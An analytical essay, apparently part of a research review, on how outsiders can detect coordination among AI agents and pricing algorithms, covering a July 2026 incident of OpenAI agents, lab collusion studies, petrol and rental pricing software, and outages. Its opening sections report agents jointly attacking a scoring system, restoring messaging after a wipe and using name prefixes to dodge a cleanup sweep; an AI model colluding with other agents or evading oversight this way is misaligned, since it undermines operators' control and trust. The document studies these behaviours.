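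A naming convention might still have carried over through training. Messages on the July board began with "zz", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, thinks the wiki episode explains this prefix. If so, the convention survived even though every message that used it was lost. Wijk and colleagues, writing before the wiki case became public, explain the prefix by conditions on the board itself. The agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top, and the agent that founded the board may have noticed an existing entry that began with the same letters. On the wiki, the Zs protected pages from an alphabetical sweep. Since the prefix was useful for a different reason in each place, agents could easily have invented it twice.

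The other test came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once. All eleven agents that an AI classifier had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that morning. Nobody has explained why. The investigators think something external ended the runs, because so many agents stopped together and none were seen discussing a common deadline.

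Activity related to the attack fell sharply once the coordinators were gone, as expected if the attack depended on them. If the remaining agents had been jointly steering towards the attack, they should have replaced the coordinators and carried on. But the number of messages would fall even if the surviving agents behaved exactly as before, by about 60 percent if 300 of 500 agents stopped. The attack had also failed to reveal anything useful about the scoring, so the survivors had a reason to abandon it. A fair test would compare how much each surviving agent did before and after, and check whether survivors took over the coordinators' work.

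The remaining agents continued to organise. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents introduced digital signatures to prove who had written a message. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. So coordination in general didn't depend on the agents that had stopped, though the earlier project may have.

### Gaps in the July evidence

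OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The investigators could not study how the behaviour had developed in training, which would be the way to test whether training to collaborate explains it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is marked with a note.

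The records are fairly complete for the period they cover. When the investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages, they could attribute 99 to agents in their data. They estimate that the data include a little over 90 percent of those agents' activity on the board. The rest is missing because some transcripts ended early or lost a section when a system reset. Some messages also went through other channels that the main record doesn't include.

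How the transcripts were selected is a bigger problem for judging joint steering. Most came from a search for agents that had interacted with the board. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that took part were at most 6 percent. The others may never have come across the board, or may have seen it and left it alone. These possibilities imply very different levels of inclination to cooperate, and data on participants can't distinguish them.

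The investigators also delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. These agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues worry that the analysis may therefore exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents in the incident were. This concern applies more to the figures on assignments and motives, which rest on AI classification, than to dated events such as the return of messaging after the wipe.

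### Plans that agents don't carry out

Even a complete record of messages can mislead if agents don't do what they say they will. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between what agents said and what they did in laboratory tasks that required teamwork, such as dividing up software jobs. In some runs, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without changing any agent's instructions or suggesting that the pair collude.

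They then compared the agents' words with their actions. An AI judge rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. To assess the actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, holding the others' choices fixed. The pair's advantage was the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the collusion rating by 0.51 on average, with a 95 percent interval of 0.35 to 0.71. It raised the pair's advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero or negative. Nakamura and colleagues call this pattern "collusion on paper", where agents plan in text to collude but often don't choose collusive actions.

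The phrase overstates the evidence for a gap. The interval for actions is wide enough to include a sizeable effect. When the researchers ran one model, GPT-4.1 mini, five times as often, the pair gained a significant advantage, although the researchers had picked this model because its effect already looked large. Some of the increase in collusive talk may also have been ordinary teamwork. In one private-channel example, an agent suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work, and the judge's scale allows a score of 2 for coordination that could be normal cooperation.

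The evidence for the opposite gap, where agents collude without saying so, is no better. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but chance alone would produce a rise in nine or ten on average.

Messages about a joint plan are not enough to show that agents acted on it. The July transcripts also record many actions, and agents only sometimes did what they said they would. Agent 49903 promoted an experiment and then removed its own version, while others promised to run risky tests and did so. The wiki contains only what agents wrote, so an outsider can't tell how often an agent that saw a posted answer went on to submit it.

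## What do market prices show about pricing algorithms?

Price data show what each pricing program did but contain no messages, which is the opposite of the gap in the wiki records. Studies of petrol stations, online shops and rental housing still give fairly good evidence that pricing software can raise prices when competing firms all use it. They give much weaker evidence about whether the programs, their vendors or the firms' managers were responsible.

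### Why a high price isn't enough

An outsider can't infer firms' *conduct* from price alone. Conduct is economists' term for how firms set prices in relation to one another, from full competition to acting as a single seller. Unknown costs are a problem here, as in regret audits, because the four sellers' price of about 2.00 could be competitive if their costs are high enough. Strong demand can also raise prices when extra units are expensive to supply.

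Watching how the price moves when demand changes can help, but the economist Timothy Bresnahan showed in 1982 that only some changes are informative. In two hypothetical markets, customers buy 3,000 − 1,000 × price units. In one, a cartel prices like a single owner, and every unit costs it 1.00. In the other, many sellers compete, and the cost of each extra unit rises with output, from about 1.00 for the first to 2.00 for the thousandth and 2.50 for the fifteen-hundredth.

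| Demand | Units customers buy | Price with competing sellers | Price with a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,000 − 1,000 × price | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Larger | 4,000 − 1,000 × price | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| More sensitive to price | 5,000 − 2,000 × price | 2.00 | 1.75 |

Competing sellers expand until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. At first, this happens at 1,000 units and a price of 2.00. The cartel also chooses 2.00 because that price earns it the most, a profit of 1.00 on each of 1,000 units. When demand grows, both prices rise to 2.50. They would stay equal after any further growth of this kind, so years of data on ordinary booms and slumps wouldn't distinguish the two markets.

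In the last row, customers still buy 1,000 units at 2.00, but they respond twice as strongly to a change in price. The competing sellers have no reason to do anything differently. The cartel can raise its profit from 1,000 to 1,125 by cutting its price to 1.75, where it earns 0.75 on each of 1,500 units.

To use this method, a researcher has to find something that changes customers' sensitivity to price without affecting sellers' costs, such as a new bus line that gives drivers an alternative to buying petrol. Even then, the result shows how sellers behave but not what caused the behaviour. A price that falls to 1.75 is consistent with sellers acting as a single owner would, whether managers made a deal, a shared vendor optimised for all its clients, or programs learned not to undercut each other.

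### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues used these data to study the effect of pricing software that became widely available in 2017. According to its developers, the software learns from past prices and sales, and most stations let it run without human intervention.

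No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four authors, explain the method in a summary with the same title. The researchers measured how many times a day each station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to shocks in the oil price and in the local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week that best divided the station's record into a before and an after. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other, and about 20 percent of stations qualified.

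Some stations will meet this rule by chance, because four measures make six possible pairs and every record has some week that divides it best. The main reason to trust the classification is that most breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading. But a station's reaction speed depends partly on its neighbour, so if one station starts changing its price ten times a day, the manager across the road may start reacting differently and look like an adopter too.

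Stations that adopt the software may also differ from those that don't. A well-run station might buy it and would have raised its margin (the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price) anyway. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a factor that makes adoption more likely but affects margins only through adoption. Their instrument was whether the brand's headquarters had adopted the software, since a brand may subsidise it for all its stations regardless of conditions at any one of them. They couldn't observe headquarters' decisions, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy.

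Suppose stations whose brand supports the software are 40 percentage points more likely to adopt it, and their margins are 0.4 cents a litre higher on average. If the brand's support affects margins only through the software, the software adds 0.4 / 0.40 = 1 cent a litre at the stations that adopted it because of that support.

Adopting pricing algorithms raised gas stations' margins by roughly 15 percent on average, according to Clark and Ershov. But Assad and colleagues found an increase only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 percent compared with markets where none did. Margins didn't change when only one station in a duopoly adopted.

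These percentages are less certain than the pattern. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), an announcement of a talk by Ershov, gives an increase of 30 percent where all competitors adopted. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in a draft that used three measures of pricing behaviour instead of four, classified about 30 percent of stations as adopters and estimated an average increase of 9 percent. In duopolies, they also found an increase only when both stations adopted.

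This pattern rules out several innocent explanations. A nationwide rise in margins would also have reached stations that didn't adopt the software. Software that forecasts demand better or tracks wholesale prices faster should also have helped stations with no competitors nearby. Those stations showed no clear gain, which is the study's best evidence that the software changed how stations compete.

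An order from headquarters is harder to rule out. If a brand introduced the software in the same month that it told its stations to stop matching discount rivals' prices, the method would attribute the effects of both to the software. The comparison with monopolies wouldn't reveal the mistake, because such an order makes no difference to a station without rivals.

Where all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the retaliation that sustains collusion among people, but a simple rule to match lower prices would also produce it.

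Quickly matching price cuts can keep prices high even if no program models this effect. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents. One cuts its price by a cent and gains 500 litres an hour, so its hourly profit rises from 80 to 105 euros until the other matches the cut. Both then earn 70 euros an hour for, say, ten hours before prices recover. If a human rival takes five hours to respond, the station that cut its price first gains an extra 125 euros and then loses 100, so the cut is profitable. If software responds in five minutes, the station gains only about 2 euros and still loses 100.

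Whether this counts as collusion depends partly on the definition. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* models firms that choose both how often to change prices and a rule for reacting to rivals. In that model, simple rules can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium, where firms do not reward or punish each other for past behaviour.

The timing of the increase gives some support to the idea that the algorithms learned to charge high prices. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, and simulated pricing algorithms also take a long time to settle on high prices. But a year is also long enough for managers to change the settings or for a vendor to update its product.

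The study is therefore good evidence that stations with the software competed less hard, and weaker evidence that they jointly steered prices. Retaliating against price cuts is a way to defend an outcome, but the records include no case in which someone made retaliation impossible. They also lack information on whether neighbouring stations used the same software. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand in the study.

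### Who steers when people write the strategy?

Software that tracks rivals' prices can also make markets more competitive. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* examines online sellers that started using repricing tools, which change a seller's price automatically when rivals change theirs. These sellers' prices then fell by 16.93 percent, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent. The study compares prices before and after sellers chose to use a tool, so part of the fall could reflect whatever prompted that choice, such as a new competitor.

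Vendors of these tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price to encourage rivals to do the same. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a seller's switch to resetting eventually raised both its competitors' prices and the market price by 11.4 percent. If one market went through both changes, its final price would be 0.9033 × 1.114 = 1.006 times the original, or almost unchanged. But the two estimates come from different sets of products, so few markets may have followed this path.

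Suppose two sellers have tools that charge 0.10 less than the cheapest rival, but never less than 10.00. They undercut each other until both are at 10.00 and stay there. Now the first seller adds a rule that resets its price to 14.00 whenever the price reaches 10.00. The second seller's tool follows to 13.90, and the undercutting starts again. The price averages about 12.00 over the cycle. But if a third seller always charges 10.10, the second seller's tool stays at 10.00 to undercut it, and the reset fails. This may be why resetting works best with few competitors.

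In this example, the second seller's program simply copies its rival's price changes, both up and down, and its owner may never have wanted higher prices. The first program isn't much more flexible. If rivals stopped following its increases, it would keep raising its price to 14.00 and losing sales.

When undercutting drove prices down, the companies that wrote the tools adapted by designing a strategy to avoid it. If a marketplace banned sudden price increases, they might design a strategy that raises prices gradually. As with the thermostat that Kenton and colleagues discuss, it makes more sense to attribute the goal to the program together with its designers than to the program alone. Sellers who pick a resetting strategy from a menu share that goal, but rivals whose tools only follow other sellers' prices do not, even though they benefit.

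An outsider would have trouble learning any of this from prices alone, because a program that discovered resetting by trial and error would produce the same zigzag in prices as one with a written rule. Knowing when a vendor added the feature and when sellers switched it on would help much more.

Resetting was still relatively rare in the data. The study fits a model in which sellers choose among the few strategies that repricing tools offer. The model predicts that the average price over a cycle would be the monopoly price, and that prices could rise significantly if the available tools stayed the same. The 11.4 percent, by contrast, is an estimate from real markets.

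### When competitors share a vendor

If competing firms use the same company's pricing software, it can coordinate their prices without any contact between them. It can also just help each firm respond faster to the market. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate these effects for US apartment buildings between 2005 and 2019. They searched old surveys, press releases and social media to find out which management companies used pricing software. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data were using it. Almost all of those used either RealPage's YieldStar or LRO, which RealPage bought from a competitor in 2017.

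In the recession of 2008–2010, rents and vacancies fell in buildings with the software relative to similar buildings without it. In the recovery of 2014–2016, rents and vacancies were both higher in the buildings with the software. The recession figures are good evidence of faster adjustment, because landlords who coordinated to keep rents high would not have cut them. The recovery figures are consistent with both faster adjustment and coordination.

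Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Faster adjustment alone, or strong local demand, would instead move rents and occupancy in the same direction. The number of neighbouring buildings using the other company's software made no statistically significant difference. But higher running costs in the neighbourhoods with the most users would also raise rents and vacancies, so this comparison can't show whether conduct or costs caused the pattern.

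Their last test uses a model of how renters choose apartments to infer each building's cost from its rent. It does this twice, once assuming that each landlord maximises its own profit and once assuming that all users of the same software maximise their total profit. These assumptions are like λ = 0 and λ = 1 in the earlier example of sellers who put a weight λ on their rivals' profits. Each assumption implies a markup for every building, and subtracting that markup from the rent gives the building's implied cost.

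Suppose two similar buildings charge $1,500 and $1,540, and the second has more neighbours that use the same pricing software. If the own-profit model implies a markup of $460 for both, their costs must be $1,040 and $1,080. If the joint-profit model implies markups of $480 and $520, both costs are $1,020. A neighbour's choice of software shouldn't affect what it costs to run a building, so the joint-profit model is more believable here. The neighbours play the same role as the change in price sensitivity in Bresnahan's example, because they change the markup coordinating landlords would want but not the cost.

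Before the 2017 purchase, the test favoured joint profit over own profit for both products. It gave no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing adds $25 a month per apartment. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is about $1.26 billion a year, less than the $1.5 billion they report.

The amount is small relative to rents because landlords who coordinate still compete with everyone else. The model predicts that a renter who leaves a building in the data because of the rent has a 79 percent chance of moving to housing outside the data. Other users of the same software therefore gain few of the tenants who leave because of a rent increase.

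The test only compares two models, and the better one could still be wrong. Calder-Wang and Kim stress that they don't observe any act of coordination. They had annual rents and no access to the software, so they couldn't tell whether it calculated rents from demand for each building separately or for all its clients' buildings together. They estimate that raising one building's rent by 1 percent typically loses it about 3.3 percent of its renters, while raising all rents in the data by 1 percent loses only about 1.3 percent overall. A program that used the second kind of figure would recommend much higher rents. If RealPage's did, a single program was influencing many rents, and the landlords didn't need to adjust to one another.

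Pooling information is another possible explanation, because landlords who know more about the market may charge different rents even if each acts alone. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose checking this by working out which costs could explain the observed rents, whatever information the landlords had, assuming nobody was rewarding or punishing past behaviour. If only implausible costs could explain them, better information isn't enough to account for the rents.

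*An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) models a vendor that wants to profit from selling a pricing program, unlike a firm that writes its own program and wants to profit from using it. The model implies that the vendor won't try to attract customers by making them compete less unless those customers coordinate their decisions to adopt the program.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose many firms have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (the average price) units. If they compete, they all charge 4 and earn 32 each. If they all use software that charges 6, they earn 36 each. But a firm that refuses the software while the others use it can charge 4.50 and earn 40.50, because it benefits from the others' high prices without charging one itself. Firms that decide independently would therefore not pay for software that only raises the common price, but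 they would pay for software that helps them adjust to changes in demand. In Harrington's model, that software leaves their average price the same.

This implies that if firms adopt the software independently, the average price users charge shouldn't depend on how many firms use it. If they have an agreement, users' prices should rise with the number of users and exceed those of non-users. In the rental data, rents rose with the share of neighbours on the same software, which fits the second prediction, although higher local costs could have had the same effect. The German results fit the model less neatly, because Harrington assumes so many firms that no single one affects the average, whereas the petrol markets had two or three stations.

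Harrington's test is meant to detect an agreement between people. A positive result would suggest that firms chose the software together. The vendor could still be supplying a simple program that adapts only to demand, so the result would not be evidence that the programs had developed a goal of their own.

### When people can overrule the software

Landlords and shopkeepers who buy pricing software can often ignore its recommendations. Building managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of RealPage's recommended rents, according to Calder-Wang and Kim. The recommendations they reject could matter a lot if a high price depends on every seller sticking to it.

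Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested this with 300 people in a laboratory. Pairs of participants sold an identical product, with no production costs, at whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers would each pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper seller. Everyone played five games of many rounds, with a new random opponent in each game. A third of the participants set all their own prices. Another third could let an algorithm make every decision in a game, and the rest could get its recommendations and override them in any round.

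The algorithm had learned a collusive strategy by playing against other algorithms. It charges 4, the monopoly price, and drops to 1 if the opponent charges anything else. If both sellers charge 1 in the same round, it returns to 4. Two copies therefore charge 4 forever, and an opponent can't profit by undercutting. The researchers told participants how well the algorithm had performed in an earlier experiment and let them practise against it.

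In the first game, market prices were 0.64 higher when people fully delegated pricing to the algorithm than when they played without it. By the fifth game, they were 0.40 lower. When the algorithm gave advice that people could override, prices were 0.43 lower than without it in the first game and 0.90 lower in the fifth. Across all five games, only the group that could override the algorithm had significantly lower prices than the group without it. The reversal under full delegation happened partly because people playing without the algorithm got better at keeping prices high.

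Both sellers had to choose the algorithm for it to work as intended. With full delegation, they did so in only about a quarter of markets after the first game. When sellers could override the algorithm, both adopted it in 62 to 72 percent of markets, but they often undercut its price. The algorithm's strategy makes undercutting costly. If one seller charges 3, the algorithm charges 1 in the next round, and it stays at 1 if that seller then charges 2. Participants tended to lower their prices with the algorithm during the punishment but often failed to return to the high price when it did.

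These results suggest caution about simulations in which programs always set the prices. They also fit the finding that petrol margins rose only where all competitors adopted pricing algorithms. But the participants used the algorithm for about an hour in a game with six possible prices, while a petrol brand can watch its software for a year and correct managers who interfere. An override can also keep a price high, for instance if a manager stops a program from starting a price war. To tell whether overrides raised or lowered prices in a real market, a researcher would need both the recommended price and the price the firm charged.

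### Are language models setting prices in the field?

The German, online and rental studies all concern older kinds of software. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no comparable study of language models setting prices in competing firms. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) explains that firms began using language models for pricing too recently to produce public data at scale. It mentions one small real case, Project Vend, in which Anthropic let Claude set prices in a shop. A single shop can show how a model handles customers and stock, but not what happens when several sellers let models set their prices.

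Researchers have therefore relied on simulations, including in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026). Financial markets are not much better documented. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, reports that most evidence on whether these agents collude or herd comes from simulated markets, and that few studies observe them trading together in live markets.

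Lee and Fish and colleagues found high prices in simulations, which is a reason to look for them in real markets but doesn't show how common they are there. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that such studies usually have identical or nearly identical agents compete in very simple markets, whereas real sellers differ in their models and in what they know about rivals. The petrol study's method may not work for language models either, because a firm that already reprices automatically could switch to one without visibly changing how often or how quickly it adjusts its prices.

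## What can outages and changes of rules reveal?

When a program crashes or a regulator changes a rule, outsiders can observe a network under conditions missing from its ordinary records. Such an event can stand in for an intervention only if its timing is unrelated to the outcome, nothing else that affects the outcome changes at the same time, and the unaffected members are a fair guide to how the affected ones would have behaved without it.

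Real accidents often break these conditions. OpenAI wiped its agents' messages in July 2026 because of what the agents were doing, and Moltbook's shutdown came with a reset of every agent's login. A pricing service that crashes under the load of a holiday sale fails when demand is unusual, so prices that day would have been unusual even without the crash.

### Comparing two groups before and after

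Suppose a new rule restricts pricing software in some towns but not in others, and a researcher records sellers' average margins in both.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with the rule | 10.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Other towns | 9.0 | 8.5 | −0.5 |

Margins fell by 0.5 in the towns without the rule, so the researcher assumes they would have fallen by 0.5 in the other towns too. The estimated effect of the rule is then −2.0 − (−0.5) = −1.5. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

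The assumption fails if the rule also changed prices in towns where it doesn't apply. Customers in those towns may drive to a town with the rule for a lower price, and local sellers may cut prices to keep them. If this spillover accounts for the whole fall of 0.5 in towns without the rule, margins would not have fallen without the rule, and its true effect where it applies is −2.0.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose margins would have fallen by 1.0 everywhere, but chains with shops in both kinds of town raised their margins by 0.5 where the rule left them free to. The table would look the same, but the true effect would be only −1.0.

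Spillovers are normal in a network because each member's actions affect what the others do. A seller that doesn't react when its rivals' software fails would be a clean comparison, but it would hardly be part of the network. Researchers can look for a comparison in a separate network, such as a distant market, though distant markets usually differ in more ways. They then have to count markets instead of sellers. An outage that hits 5,000 sellers in one market is only one observation, and anything else that happened there that week could explain the result.

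Comparing stopped agents with running ones misleads most when a network behaves as joint steering predicts. Suppose 100 agents each repair 10 web pages a day, and a fault stops half of them. If the other 50 double their work to 20 pages each, the network still repairs 1,000 pages a day. Each stopped agent repairs 10 fewer pages and each running agent 10 more, so a researcher who compares the two halves will conclude that the fault reduced repairs by 20 pages per stopped agent, even though the total did not change. Anyone looking for joint steering needs to track the network's total as well as the difference between the halves.

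### What should happen when a part fails?

Each of the five explanations for coordinated behaviour makes a rough prediction about failures.

| Explanation | One member stops or goes wrong | One channel closes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint steering | Others take over its part and the outcome recovers | Members find another channel |
| An operator's direction | The outcome recovers once a person notices | A person opens another channel |
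| Shared training | Others carry on as before | Little changes, since the agents didn't need contact |
| Copying | Others imitate its new behaviour | Members drift apart |
| Separate self-interest | Each adjusts as far as it gains by doing so | Each looks for a substitute if one is worth the cost |

These are tendencies, and a single recovery rarely shows which explanation is right. If the shared model fails, for example, the shared-training explanation predicts that every agent running on it will stop at once.

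When an outcome recovers after a failure, the recovery can easily be the work of people. Operators lose money when an outcome slips, so they restart programs, rewrite instructions or change suppliers, and a platform will repair a missing data feed because its customers complain. In a record of daily prices, these repairs would look like the network recovering by itself. Failures that last only minutes give people little time to step in, but they also give the programs little time to find another route, while failures that last several weeks give both plenty of time.

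### Wikipedia without its main anti-vandalism bot

*When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) examines four outages of ClueBot NG, one of the most prolific bots that remove vandalism from the English Wikipedia. The outages occurred in the first half of 2011 and each lasted days to weeks. While the bot was down, the time it took to undo a damaging edit almost doubled. A significantly smaller share of the edits made during the outages was quickly undone, but other editors and programs eventually undid the damaging ones.

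Wikipedia therefore depended on the bot more for speed than for the final result. Because the slowdown occurred in four separate outages, it is less likely that an unrelated event caused it each time.

The eventual recovery is compensation, and people probably did most of it. The paper's abstract attributes the work to "other agents", which could include bots, but Geiger (2013), in a summary with the same title, writes that "human agents" took it over.

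It isn't clear that anybody adjusted to the bot's absence, either. Vandalism that the bot misses stays on the page until someone comes across it. Suppose a volunteer checks 50 recent edits every evening and undoes the bad ones. There might be 2 bad edits among the 50 when the bot is running and 10 when it isn't. The volunteer would then repair five times as much damage by following the same routine, and may not know the bot is down. To show that editors were defending the encyclopedia together, a researcher would have to find that they checked more edits than usual, or moved to the pages the bot used to monitor.

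### Trading while ChatGPT was down

ChatGPT's outages are much shorter. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that US share trading declined significantly during them. The study used eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an account from the researchers' university. They lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, and the researchers checked the news to make sure no other service had failed at the same time.

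Chong estimates that trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent of its average during ChatGPT outages. Lee, in a later account from the same university, *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts the fall at roughly 6 percent. Either figure would mean that many investors relied on ChatGPT within a year of its release. The fall did not begin until about 30 minutes into an outage, so investors were probably using the chatbot to digest information, not to place orders. It was also larger for firms with fresh news, which is consistent with that use.

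*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines whether ChatGPT makes investors act alike, a question closer to the subject of joint steering. It covers 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024, and compares each five-minute interval with the same interval for the same share on the previous five trading days. During the outages, trading volume among retail investors (individuals who trade for themselves) fell by 5.6 percent.

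Share prices also moved together less during outages. Across the market, a single common pattern could explain 17.0 percent of the variation in returns in normal periods and 11.4 percent during outages. Within industries, the figure fell from 20.8 to 14.1 percent. He concludes that ChatGPT had been giving many investors similar views, which made their trades more alike.

This is what we would expect from shared training when the shared model fails, although here the model was advising people rather than trading. Investors who were only imitating one another could have carried on without ChatGPT. The result is not evidence of joint steering, because people who take similar advice from one source need not react to each other.

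Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5 percent during the outages, which is a lot to attribute to a fall of about 6 percent in retail trading. If the 21 outages happened to come on quiet afternoons, prices would have moved less and shared fewer swings whether or not ChatGPT was working. The data contain about 1.6 million observations of individual shares, but only 21 outages from which to estimate a market-wide effect. The study also has no records of individual accounts or of what investors asked ChatGPT, so it can't connect anyone's use of the chatbot to a trade.

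Prices moved less during outages in both studies, but the explanations differ. Cheng and colleagues think there was less informed trading, and they find that trading with the help of AI makes prices more informative in the long run. He, who wrote the second study, thinks there was less collective overreaction. Informed trades should change prices permanently, whereas price changes caused by overreaction should reverse. Consistent with overreaction, the price effects of heavy retail selling in the second study tended to reverse in normal periods, and outages weakened this pattern, but most of those estimates were only marginally significant.

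Both could be right, but at different levels of adoption. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* models investors whose AI tools provide useful information but also produce correlated errors. In the model, the market becomes more efficient as investors start adopting the tools, then less efficient as adoption increases further.

Investors can also switch to another chatbot when ChatGPT fails, in which case these studies understate how much investors depend on AI. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that addresses this by using outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

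Outages have continued since the period Cheng and He studied. Asia Business Daily's *How Many Times This Year?* reports that ChatGPT had its third disruption of 2026 by 12 May and that Claude had also failed frequently. Such outages could now reveal more about networks of agents, because they can interrupt programs that act on their own as well as people seeking advice.

In the small market, for instance, a Claude outage could freeze three of the four prices. An outsider could then see whether the fourth seller undercuts rivals that can't retaliate. If it doesn't change its price, it may be acting as part of a group, or it may not have noticed. The outsider would also have to know which model each firm uses, and firms seldom publish that.

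### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023 and lifted the ban about four weeks later. The ban looked like a good natural experiment because its timing was unrelated to programmers' work and programmers elsewhere in Europe kept their access. But studies of it reached very different results.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 professional users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian users' output, measured by software releases, fell by about half in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Releases were rare to begin with. On a given day, about 2.4 percent of the users who belonged to an organisation published one, and the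 ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on the site did not change significantly.

A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper with an analysis that covered more than 36,000 users and used other measures of output. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect, apart from a small drop in how often Italians closed issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing these programmers down, though they acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have been distracting them.

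Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for novices. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for about four months and estimated that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4 percent and that novices depended on it most. They attribute the difference to the length of the study period, since Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only four working days before the ban with four after it. A longer period captures slower effects, but it also allows more time for other events in Italy to affect the results.

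All three papers compare Italy, which was under a ban, with only two or three other countries, so a coincidence that affected only Italy could distort their results even with thousands of users. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) checked for this by repeating their analysis as if the ban had begun a week earlier, and then as if it had begun before Easter 2022. Neither false start date produced a similar pattern.

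Spillovers are harder to exclude, because programmers in different countries work on the same projects. In one check, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italians with other Europeans on the same project and found tentative signs that experienced Italians produced less. This comparison removes differences between projects, but colleagues on the same project are also the people most likely to react. If a colleague in France took over an Italian's work, the gap between them would exaggerate the Italian's loss, and the project might have lost nothing.

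People also shared instructions online for getting around the ban, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, jumped in Italy within days. Other AI tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, stayed available. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound, but Bonabi and colleagues report checks suggesting that switching tools or using VPNs made little difference.

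This workaround shows why finding another route isn't enough to establish joint steering. Thousands of people regained access at about the same time, and some copied the method from others, but each just wanted to use ChatGPT.

Investors seem to have thought the ban mattered more. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) report in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that shares of Italian firms more exposed to the technology fell about 9 percent relative to those of less exposed firms during the ban. The gap measures what investors expected. Part of it could also come from investors moving money from the more exposed firms to the less exposed ones, which is again a spillover.

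### When one petrol company lost sight of its rivals

A change of rules in Australia comes closer to a test of joint steering, although the members of the network were companies, not AI agents. Five large petrol retailers shared their prices through a private platform called Informed Sources. Each retailer uploaded the prices at all its stations every 15 or 30 minutes and could see the others' prices, but drivers could not.

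In 2014 Australia's competition regulator alleged that the retailers could use the platform to propose price rises, watch the response and punish anyone who didn't follow. Under the settlement, one of the five, Coles, left the platform and could no longer see the others' prices. Informed Sources then started collecting Coles's prices by hand and passing them on, so the other four could still see all the prices.

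Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that margins rose by around 50 percent after the change, or 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals. Coles lost a third of its market share and its daily profits rose by only 4 percent, while its rivals' profits rose by 38 to 77 percent. The regulator had expected the settlement to increase competition.

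Byrne and colleagues suggest that Coles's prices became more predictable because, without up-to-date information, it changed them less often. When Coles set a high price, its rivals could expect that price to last, so they could raise their own and still be cheaper. Coles could in turn expect them to follow its increases. On this account, nobody had to be trying to restore the old prices, and margins in fact rose well above their earlier level.

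The estimates compare the same market before and after the settlement, allowing for changes in wholesale costs. The researchers found no other major change in the market's structure at the time. Two of the five researchers had worked on the case for the regulator and one for 7-Eleven, another of the retailers.

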